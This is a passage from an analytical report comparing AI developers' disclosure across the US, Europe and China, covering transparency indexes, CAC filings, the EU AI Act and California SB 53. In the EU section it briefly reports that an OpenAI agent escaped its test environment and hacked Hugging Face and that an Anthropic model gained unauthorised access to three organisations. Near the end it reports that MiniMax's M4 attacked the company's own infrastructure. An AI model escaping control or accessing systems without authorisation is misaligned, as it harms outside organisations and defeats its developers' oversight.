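| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |

It is tempting to read this as a year of progress followed by a collapse, but the three editions didn't measure the same thing.

The 2024 edition used the same 100 indicators as the first but collected the information differently. In 2023 the Stanford team searched public documents. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies then wrote their own reports and could add facts they had never published. They did so for 16.6 indicators on average. If each had earned a point, the average without them would have been about 41, close to the scores in the years before and after. Much of the apparent progress came from the reports companies wrote for the index. OpenAI had the same chance to add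 information and gained one point.

The 2025 edition changed the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained for. A company that published the same documents in both years could easily have lost points.

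The mix of companies also changed, which affects the trend. Six companies appear in all three editions. Their average rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, but all of the net gain came from AI21 Labs and Amazon. The average for the other four, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, fell from 44.5 to 38.3.

Mistral's score fell 37 points for at least two reasons besides the new indicators. The company wrote its own report in 2024, while the Stanford team compiled the one for 2025. The model also changed, from the open Mistral 7B to the closed Medium 3. Meta's 29-point fall is better evidence that a developer actually disclosed less, because Meta wrote its own report both times and both models had open weights.

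The most reliable comparisons are of single facts. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta's missing chip count is another example. Stricter scoring can't explain these changes, because the companies left the information out.

None of this can show an inversion, because the Index has no Chinese scores before 2025. The Stanford team approached the Chinese company 01.AI in 2024, but 01.AI was not among the 14 developers that submitted reports. In 2025, Zhipu did not reply, and 01.AI and Baidu declined to take part.

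Applying the 2023 indicators to Chinese papers from that time would fill part of the gap. On compute, GLM-130B would probably have earned at least two of the seven points, one for the training dates and one for the hardware. That is 29%, twice the score of GPT-4 or PaLM 2 and about half that of Llama 2. On this one topic, a Chinese developer had probably disclosed more than the developers of the closed Western models before the first Index came out.

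### A Western retreat more than a Chinese advance

The decline in disclosure by Western developers is much better documented than any increase by Chinese developers. OpenAI said in writing that it was disclosing less and gave its reasons. Meta's decline was uneven. Llama 3 came with a long technical paper in 2024, but Meta disclosed less about Llama 4 than it had about LLaMA and Llama 2. The Index's like-for-like comparisons confirm parts of this decline.

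The evidence that Chinese developers have become more open is weaker, because they already disclosed a lot. DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1 include some details that the GLM-130B paper did not emphasise, such as the rental cost of the chips, but Chinese developers have published architecture, hardware and failed attempts since at least 2022. The quality of their models has changed more than their level of disclosure. Few people outside China had a reason to study PanGu-α closely in 2021, while DeepSeek's reports describe models that competitors want to copy.

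Western and Chinese developers therefore seem to have disclosed about equally on size, architecture and training method at first, with perhaps a small Western lead in 2020 and 2021. The leading closed Western developers then stopped publishing these details, while most of the Chinese ones continued. By the strict definition, the gap opened from near zero, so calling it an inversion overstates the earlier Western lead. The claim of an inversion has more support if "Western" means OpenAI, because GPT-3's paper was at least as complete as any Chinese paper of its time and OpenAI has since come to disclose much less than DeepSeek.

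### Safety disclosure had no comparable starting point

Before GPT-4, developers on both sides published a little about risks, mostly about offensive or biased text. GPT-3's paper has sections on misuse, bias and energy use. Touvron and colleagues ran LLaMA on 100,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, and found that the larger versions' replies were often more toxic. The GLM-130B paper reports tests of bias and toxicity, with better results than other models of similar size. A reader comparing these passages just before GPT-4 came out would have had trouble telling which side took safety more seriously.

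With GPT-4, OpenAI cut its technical disclosure but expanded its safety disclosure. The report withheld the model's size but included an extensive system card, which covered risks such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the spread of weapons, and described how OpenAI had outside experts try to make the model misbehave. No Chinese developer seems to have published anything similar at the time, so the Western lead in disclosure about dangerous abilities probably dates from about then. There is no sign that Chinese developers led on this measure earlier, or that either side disclosed much before then.

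Western safety disclosure has not risen steadily since then either. In the 2023 Index, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 43% on risks and 50% on mitigations. In 2025 they averaged 40% and 50%. The two editions use different indicators, so their scores are only loosely comparable. Although the averages were stable, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher on both topics than they had in 2023, while Meta dropped from 57% to 20% on risks and from 60% to zero on mitigations.

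Even OpenAI now discloses less on some points. Its system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems detect misuse, and how the company warns, suspends or bans the users responsible. Wan and colleagues found that the o3 card, published two years later, had far less on enforcement, mainly a remark that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request might break the rules.

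## What the law requires, and who gets to see it

The comparisons so far use public documents. Developers also send documents to governments, often because the law requires it. If Chinese developers tell their government much more than Western developers tell theirs, the public record makes them look more secretive than they are.

### How China registers a generative AI service

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. It makes two filings, one for the algorithm and one for the service.

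The algorithm filing rules predate ChatGPT. They apply to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any popular chatbot. Under the main rule, quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a provider has ten working days from launch to report its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public. The deadline suggests the drafters intended a simple registration after launch rather than a licence. According to Sabio's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, a company registers itself and then each product, names the staff responsible, and describes its monitoring and emergency plans.

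The service filing, under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, is more demanding. It applies to companies that run a model they have developed or fine-tuned. An app that only calls another company's filed model goes through a lighter registration, as AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* explains. For a developer such as DeepSeek, the steps are roughly these:

1. The company assesses its training data, model and safeguards against a national list of safety requirements.
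2. It sends the assessment report to the CAC's local office, together with an application form, the terms of service and lists of keywords it blocks.
3. Officials review the file and may send it back for changes. The compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions lists thin keyword lists, particularly on politics, as a common reason for rejection.
4. The CAC adds the approved service to a public list.

The regulator learns a lot from the two filings. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, mentions technical documentation, risk management, data protection, human oversight, content moderation, and assessments of accuracy and robustness. The CAC can take down a service that has skipped the filing process, and is more likely to do so if the service has many users or produces illegal content.

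### What the safety assessment covers

The requirements come from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Some of the rules in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) are common internationally. Others make sense only on a censored internet, such as those on how a model should answer questions about Chinese history and politics. The document also added an assessment of the hardware and software a model depends on.

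The committee lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that the draft required developers to blacklist any source of training data with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. In the 2024 version, at least 90% of a model's answers to test questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. The last rule stops developers from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

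The assessment overlaps only slightly with an American system card. TC260 tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, but the pass marks are for content, and a model could meet all of them without anyone measuring whether it can help make a pathogen. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at a Beijing university, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese rules on frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time.

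### What the Chinese public sees

The CAC's list gives little more than the name of each service, the company behind it and the date. The algorithm registry adds a short description that the provider wrote for publication. The regulator does not publish the assessment reports.

The lists are still useful. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium analysed 3,739 generative AI tools in the algorithm registry in 2025. In a passage quoted in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, she asked readers to imagine a definitive list of all public-facing generative algorithms in the United States. The United States has no such list, so China is ahead in disclosing which services exist.

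The filings also show that published results greatly understate how much safety information Chinese developers produce. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese models. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* shows that 302 services had completed the filing process by the end of 2024, and its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records another 48 in January and February 2026. Each filing should include a safety assessment. The counts aren't directly comparable, since one service can use several models and many of the companies that filed aren't among the nine in the SemiAnalysis study, but the regulator must have several times as many safety reports as the public.

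China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to put a visible or audible mark on machine-made content that could mislead people, and to embed hidden data identifying the provider in the file. These labels can warn people that a photograph is fake, but they don't disclose how the developer built or tested the model.

When the labelling rules took effect, DeepSeek also published an algorithm disclosure page, which explains in plain language how its models work and how it trains them. Stanford CRFM quotes DeepSeek's statement there that it obtains some data from third parties under signed agreements. DeepSeek doesn't name the suppliers, but this is more than it disclosed in the supplement to the Nature paper on R1, where it described V3's training data only as web pages and e-books. DeepSeek earned its two points for data processing in the Transparency Index for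 a passage, apparently on the same page, about filtering out hate speech, pornography, spam and possible copyright infringement. Pages like this add to technical disclosure, but much less than DeepSeek's voluntary technical reports do.

### Tests by a state-linked institute

CAICT, a state-linked research institute, tests models separately from the filing process, and companies register to take part. In July 2025 it released safety and security results for 15 models from three companies: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

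CAICT did not reveal which two models were high-risk, and the totals show very little about each company's models and nothing about any individual model. Eleven models were medium or high risk. At most six of those can have come from DeepSeek and Zhipu, so at least five of the nine Qwen models were in the upper two categories. Only four models were in the lower two categories, so at least two of the six from DeepSeek and Zhipu were also medium or high risk, but the totals don't show which of the two companies made them. The tests were about writing code, but someone choosing between a Qwen and a GLM model for that purpose could not use the results.

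A CAICT report from November 2025 similarly identifies a reasoning model only as a domestic model released in 2025. The model produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT does sometimes name a model. In a joint test with the company Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's chains of reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new kind of content risk.

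CAICT planned to run tests in June and July 2026, issue certificates and publicise the results. If it names the models, Chinese buyers will be able to use the results. The July 2025 results are better evidence that developers cooperate with a state-linked tester than that they disclose risks to the public.

### What the European Union makes public

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This makes it the closest thing to a common disclosure law for American and Chinese developers. Most of the information it requires is confidential, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The main public document is a summary of the training data.

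The Commission's six-page template for this summary covers the model, the sources of its data, and how the developer handled copyright and illegal content. The sources section includes public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and machine-generated text. Developers must also list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, according to PYMNTS. But they can give the size of the data in broad ranges, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises as a weak standard.

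The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later, and most companies waited. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. On 7 August, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) assessed 39 summaries and reported that 20 were still missing. It mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. No company had listed the websites it crawled, and OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol.

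The group could find only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had all recently released models but apparently published none. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral each had at least one. With the two groups of developers from the opening section, and Meta conservatively counted as having none, the gap is

5/6 − 1/8 ≈ +0.71

in favour of the Western developers. This is an exception to the Chinese lead in technical disclosure, though the summaries are too thin to help an engineer much. It is also the clearest sign that a disclosure law can work, because the number of summaries rose nearly eightfold in seven months.

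### What goes only to European regulators

The AI Act has further requirements for models with "systemic risk", its term for the dangers posed by the most advanced models. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are building such a model, then assess and reduce its risks. The Commission's AI Office has received information from developers and discussed it with them since 2025, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but the public sees almost none of this.

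The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, but that figure leaves out later training and some of the attention arithmetic, so the true total may well be over. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and would cross the line after

10²⁵ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens,

barely more than the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used for the much smaller K2. K3 is therefore very probably covered. Open weights don't exempt a model with systemic risk, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026).

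Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. None of the Chinese companies in the Transparency Index had signed by late 2025, and none appeared on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. That list, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. About 190 organisations, including Meta, signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, but no Chinese developer of large models did. The only Chinese-owned signatory Huxiu mentions is the computer maker Lenovo.

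A company that doesn't sign the code still has the same legal duties, but has to prove compliance in some other way. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside testers and monitoring. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a training summary, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later said the first requests went to developers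 "around the world" but named no companies, so it is unclear whether any were Chinese.

The known cases involve American companies. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or order it to withdraw a model, but only requests for information have been reported so far. Capacity may be a problem,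 as the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### California's law

California requires more public safety disclosure than the EU does. Its Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, contains the first enforceable US rules for the most advanced models, according to the think tank Brookings. Developers' main duties under the law, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), are to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

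The duties depend on the developer's size. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and update it every year. Their transparency reports must summarise the companies' assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to publish a framework, according to the law firm Steptoe.

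These thresholds apply to developers of any nationality, but the compute threshold probably excludes most Chinese ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, but it has not published the parameter count or training data of Qwen3.7-Max, so outsiders can't tell whether the law covers that model or which safety duties Alibaba has.

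Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training datasets, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). Unlike SB 53, it covers technical disclosure.

| Duty | Recipient | Public? | Kind of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: algorithm filing | CAC | Only a short description | Both |
| China: service filing and safety assessment | CAC and its local offices | Only a basic listing | Mostly safety (content) |
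| China: content labels | Users and platforms | Yes | Neither; labels identify outputs |
| EU: summary of training data | Public | Yes | Technical |
| EU: technical documentation | AI Office on request; companies that build on the model | No | Mostly technical |
| EU: systemic-risk assessments and incident reports | AI Office | Mostly no | Safety |
| California SB 53: frameworks and transparency reports | Public | Yes | Mostly safety |
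| California SB 53: incident reports and internal-use risks | State emergency office | No | Safety |
| California AB 2013: summary of training datasets | Public | Yes | Technical |

### Whether the law explains the Western safety lead

Only the California rules in this table oblige developers to publish the kind of results found in a system card. That requirement doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about risks than DeepSeek, because the gap is older than the requirement. OpenAI published GPT-4's system card in March 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act and almost three years before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute and the Transparency Index both found a Western lead in 2025, when SB 53 was not yet in effect.

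Companies may have acted early because they expected regulation. California's legislature passed a bill stricter than SB 53 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. But Anthropic supported SB 53, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, while business groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework and system cards, so for it the law mostly made existing practice compulsory and required the same of competitors.

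The differences among Western companies also count against a legal explanation. Mistral is based in the EU and signed the whole Code of Practice, yet it received the lowest score in the institute's July 2026 grades. xAI is subject to California's law but scored less than a third as much as OpenAI. If legal duties determined how much companies publish about safety, these companies' scores should have been much closer.

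SB 53 could still help preserve the lead. No American law of this kind was in force when Meta's Transparency Index scores for risks and safeguards fell. A large developer would now risk a penalty if it stopped publishing a framework or released a new frontier model without a transparency report. The penalty is small for a company of that size, though the public embarrassment might matter more.

European law may also be influencing Chinese developers. DeepSeek's December policy covers the four areas of risk that the Code of Practice specifies and uses the EU's term "systemic risk". This doesn't prove that DeepSeek wrote the policy for EU regulators, but a company that expected questions from the AI Office would have had good reason to prepare such a document.

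### Whether filing with a regulator counts as disclosure

A filing with the CAC is disclosure to the state, so it doesn't change the gap in public disclosure. It can still matter for safety, because a regulator that reads an assessment can block a launch, unlike a member of the public reading a system card. In this respect China's process is stricter than the American and European ones, since neither the EU nor California approves models before release.

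The filing protects people mainly within China, though, because the duty applies to services offered to the Chinese public. A programmer in Brazil who downloads DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face gets no report with them, and the keyword filters that helped DeepSeek pass the assessment stay on its servers. The Chinese requirements are also least specific about the risks that worry foreign governments most, such as help with biological weapons.

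A comparison that counts what Chinese companies tell the CAC should also count what American companies tell the AI Office and California. Nobody outside these offices can compare the files, so the size of the gap in disclosure to governments is unknown, and it probably varies by subject. Chinese regulators likely know more about political content, blocked keywords and the screening of training data, while the AI Office likely knows more about dangerous abilities and about incidents in which a model escaped its developer's control.

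Both systems also depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. Chinese developers assess their own models before they file. In Europe, an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and called for the means to check them, for instance on computing power and test results. An advantage of public disclosure is that other researchers can challenge the results. CAISI could find that DeepSeek V4 was weaker than its technical report suggested only because DeepSeek had published its scores.

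## Why developers publish or withhold, and whether the pattern will last

Chinese developers publish details of how they train their models by choice. No law requires DeepSeek, for example, to disclose how it set the learning rate of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Whether these developers continue to publish depends largely on why they started. Luong considers it an open question whether China's open approach comes from "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity".

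If publishing is a preference that has hardened into a norm, Chinese developers should keep doing it after they catch up with the Americans. If it is the strategy of companies that are behind, they should publish less as they get closer, and Western companies that fall behind should publish more. The reasoning behind this catch-up explanation is simple. Write B for what a developer gains by publishing, such as users, recruits and goodwill. Write C for what it loses because customers run the model on their own machines and rivals copy its methods. The loss depends on g, the number of months by which the developer trails the frontier. Rivals can learn little from a model that is a year behind their own and a great deal from the best model in the world, so C grows as g shrinks. The developer publishes as long as

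B > C(g).

Suppose, for illustration, that publishing brings a company $100 million a year and costs it $600 million divided by g, the number of months it is behind. At twelve months behind, the cost is $50 million, so the company publishes. It stops when it is less than six months behind, because the cost then exceeds the $100 million benefit. At three months, for example, the cost is $200 million.

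### What developers gain

Free weights attract users, especially abroad. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, just ahead of American developers at 15.8%. A Xinhua article, Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), put the Chinese share at 41% for the year to July 2026. The two sources may count downloads differently, but the rise is too large for that to explain all of it. An investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* expects the shift to cost closed American developers some of their future revenue.

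This explains openness better than it explains technical disclosure. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on Qwen wants free weights and low running costs, and doesn't need to know how Alibaba kept the training error from spiking.

Reputation is a better explanation for the long technical reports. Researchers at Chinese labs see open releases as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups how an open release could help them find investors and staff. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave similar reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that the company lost nothing by publishing, that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that DeepSeek would not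 switch to closed models. Liang was speaking before V3, when DeepSeek had few foreign users and no lead to protect. Under the catch-up explanation, too, a company in that position would lose little by publishing, so his remark about closed models may not reflect a norm.

The shortage of advanced chips gives Chinese developers a reason to share solutions. MiniMax subtitled its launch post for M4, its December flagship, "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints", and named the limited domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, as a primary constraint. Its engineers redesigned the attention mechanism so that the model stores a quarter as much data per token as its predecessor, and moved most of that data to ordinary solid-state drives. Any rival with the same Huawei chips can now try this. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026)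 traces the spread of one such idea, DeepSeek's sparse attention. Z.ai, Tencent and Moonshot all adopted versions of it, while Alibaba and MiniMax developed their own variants. If each company had kept its work secret, each would have had to run similar experiments on scarce chips.

The same shortage makes releasing weights attractive. Webster points out that a start-up with too few chips has to choose between serving its users and training its next model. When the weights are public, other companies can do some of the serving on their own chips.

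The Chinese government encourages openness, though less firmly than people often assume. Luong describes subsidies for companies that use AI models, and some provinces have offered to halve data centres' electricity bills. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called on the world to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers read as firm support for open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was about security and control, and the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan that predates large language models. He thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against security and control. Meinhardt and colleagues think state support has mattered a lot but may not last.

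Competition can also force a company to publish. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of proprietary models until June 2025, when the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such reversals partly to the success of open models with generous licences. Competitive pressure could also reverse this norm of openness if a few leading companies closed their models and did well.

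### What developers risk

Copyright gives developers a strong reason to conceal where their training text came from. Meta's first LLaMA paper, from February 2023, named its sources, including Books3, a collection copied from a pirate library. That July a group of authors sued Meta, and their complaint in *Kadrey v. Meta* relied on that list. Llama 2 came out the same month with only a vague reference to public sources. Meta had probably settled on that wording before the suit, but the case showed other developers that naming their sources could help plaintiffs sue them.

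Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and a court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement is about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. At that rate, a developer that published a list of 100,000 pirated titles would give plaintiffs a case worth $300 million. The law on training itself is less clear. Two California judges accepted AI companies' fair-use defence in June 2025, but one of them said that such copying will often be illegal.

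These lawsuits help explain why developers on both sides disclose so little about their training data. They can't explain why Anthropic withholds Claude's size while DeepSeek publishes V4's, because authors have no grounds to sue over a parameter count.

The fear that rivals will copy a design fits that difference much better. OpenAI gave competition as one of its two reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, and Luong notes that American developers have strong incentives to treat their training know-how, infrastructure and data mix as trade secrets. American companies have also spent more on what they are protecting. Four of the country's technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, mostly to build data centres, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, though one estimate for China was as high as $98 billion.

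OpenAI's other reason was safety. Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold weights, since anyone who has them can remove the safeguards, but knowing that a model has 61 layers is of little use to a criminal. Safety could still justify secrecy about design if publication helped less careful developers catch up. That argument is hard to separate from the commercial one, because both would justify keeping the same information from the same companies.

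### Distillation as a test of candour

Companies have reason to publish things that make them look clever, to gain reputation and goodwill. A better test of their candour is whether they disclose facts that could embarrass them, such as their use of distillation.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation in general as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), which leaves open what the six companies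 did. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

DeepSeek has addressed part of the question. In the supplement to its Nature paper on R1, it disclosed that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It added that it had not deliberately included such text in the final phase of V3's initial training. For V4, it reported filtering out mass-produced machine text. DeepSeek deserves some credit for this, since few companies volunteer that their model may have learned from a competitor's. But these statements cover only initial training and text that entered the data by accident. Distillation usually happens in later training, and the agencies made their accusation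 almost two years after V3 came out.

DeepSeek is much more forthcoming when the stronger model is its own. It published a detailed account of training smaller models on R1's answers, and found that this worked far better than reinforcement learning alone. If a developer trained on samples from Claude or GPT and didn't mention it, the published recipe would be missing one of its most effective steps. An engineer who followed that recipe would get a weaker model and might blame her own data.

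Nothing published so far proves or rules out such an omission at DeepSeek. Western developers are no easier to check on this, as Anthropic's June system card mentions machine-generated text only in passing.

Distillation gives the leading companies another reason to be secretive. A model trained on another model's full chain of reasoning usually learns more than one trained only on the final answers. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users in 2024 and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full a few months later. The catch-up explanation predicts this difference, because only OpenAI had a lead in reasoning models to protect.

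### Which Chinese flagships are still open

Chinese developers' openness has at least four plausible explanations, and they imply different behavior as a developer nears the frontier.

| Explanation | Weights | Design details |
|---|---|---|
| Settled norm | Still public | Still public |
| Catching up | Increasingly closed | Increasingly secret |
| Chip shortage | Closed once the developer has enough chips to serve its users | May stay public |
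| Fear of misuse | Late, restricted or closed | Mostly still public |

Weight releases alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, since three of the four predict that a successful developer might stop releasing weights. Whether developers publish design details is more informative. Five Chinese developers now differ on whether they release the weights of their recent flagships, but all five have published the models' total size.

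| Flagship | Total parameters | Weights in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Open |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Open since 5 November |
| Hy4 Preview (Tencent) | 770 billion | Open |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | Closed |
| M4 (MiniMax) | 2.74 trillion | Promised after safety tests |

Alibaba has changed its policy repeatedly. It kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max closed. In August 2026 it launched Qwen3.8-Max and promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). That was the first Max model with public weights, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum (*Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, 2026). Three months later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It promised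 to open only the smaller Qwen4 models, and had released one with 35 billion parameters by 4 December.

There are two problems with reading this as a company closing its best model as it catches up. The first is that Qwen4-Max isn't especially close to the frontier. In Alibaba's own comparison, it came first on 4 of 16 benchmarks, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1, a stronger model, eleven days earlier. If closeness to the frontier were decisive, Moonshot should have closed its model before Alibaba did.

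Differences in computing resources may explain this better. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and can sell access to Qwen4-Max on its own machines. Meinhardt and colleagues describe DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as facing tighter limits on computing power. This would mean that Alibaba closed its flagship because it had the computing power to serve customers itself, and that Moonshot might do the same if it had enough chips.

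The other problem is that Alibaba became more open about design over the same period. It withheld the parameter count and architecture of Qwen3.7-Max. For Qwen4-Max, which was equally closed, it disclosed 2.4 trillion total and 71 billion active parameters, and said it had redesigned the attention, the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers) and the connections between layers. A company guarding its methods from rivals would be unlikely to reveal this much. The disclosures fall well short of a V3-style report, but they show that a developer can stop releasing weights and still publish more about a model's design.

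DeepSeek has moved the other way on one item. It published the chip count and GPU hours for V3 but not for V4, although V4's weights are open. Possible reasons are competition and the political sensitivity of its chips, since a precise account would reveal how far it depends on Nvidia or Huawei. In its December risk policy, DeepSeek also promises less disclosure on design than on safety. According to 程, the policy commits the company to a model card with every release but to a technical report only where appropriate. A card would still disclose the parameter count and basic architecture, but most of what competitors have borrowed from DeepSeek, such as its routing method and its fix for imprecise arithmetic, came from the technical reports.

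### MiniMax's delayed weights

MiniMax launched M4 on 4 December and released its technical report before its weights, whereas Moonshot had promised both together for Kimi K3. MiniMax plans to publish the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). The download page so far holds only the report and a notice that the weights will follow, according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026).

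MiniMax's delay of M4's weights for safety tests fits a fear of misuse, and so does its decision to publish details of the design first. The launch post gives the model's size, the number of attention layers (68) and the compute used for reinforcement learning, equivalent to 20% of the initial training compute. A company worried mainly about competitors would have held back the design at least as carefully as the weights. MiniMax also has little to fear from developers at the frontier. In its own comparison, M4 beat all open models on 27 of 30 benchmarks, but on one coding test it scored 33.0 against 48.8 for Claude Fable 5.2.

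MiniMax had specific reasons for caution. During testing, M4 attacked the company's own infrastructure, and MiniMax left some of the model's abilities out of the public version. On 20 November it had also published research with an internal model, MIM, which solved 55 of 94 previously unsolved puzzles in a public cryptography challenge. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that MiniMax released the attack code but not MIM, and that qualified researchers can ask for access by email. The schemes MIM broke came from competitions and research and don't include the main standards in everyday use. It is unusual for a Chinese developer to describe in detail what a model can do while giving the public no access to it.

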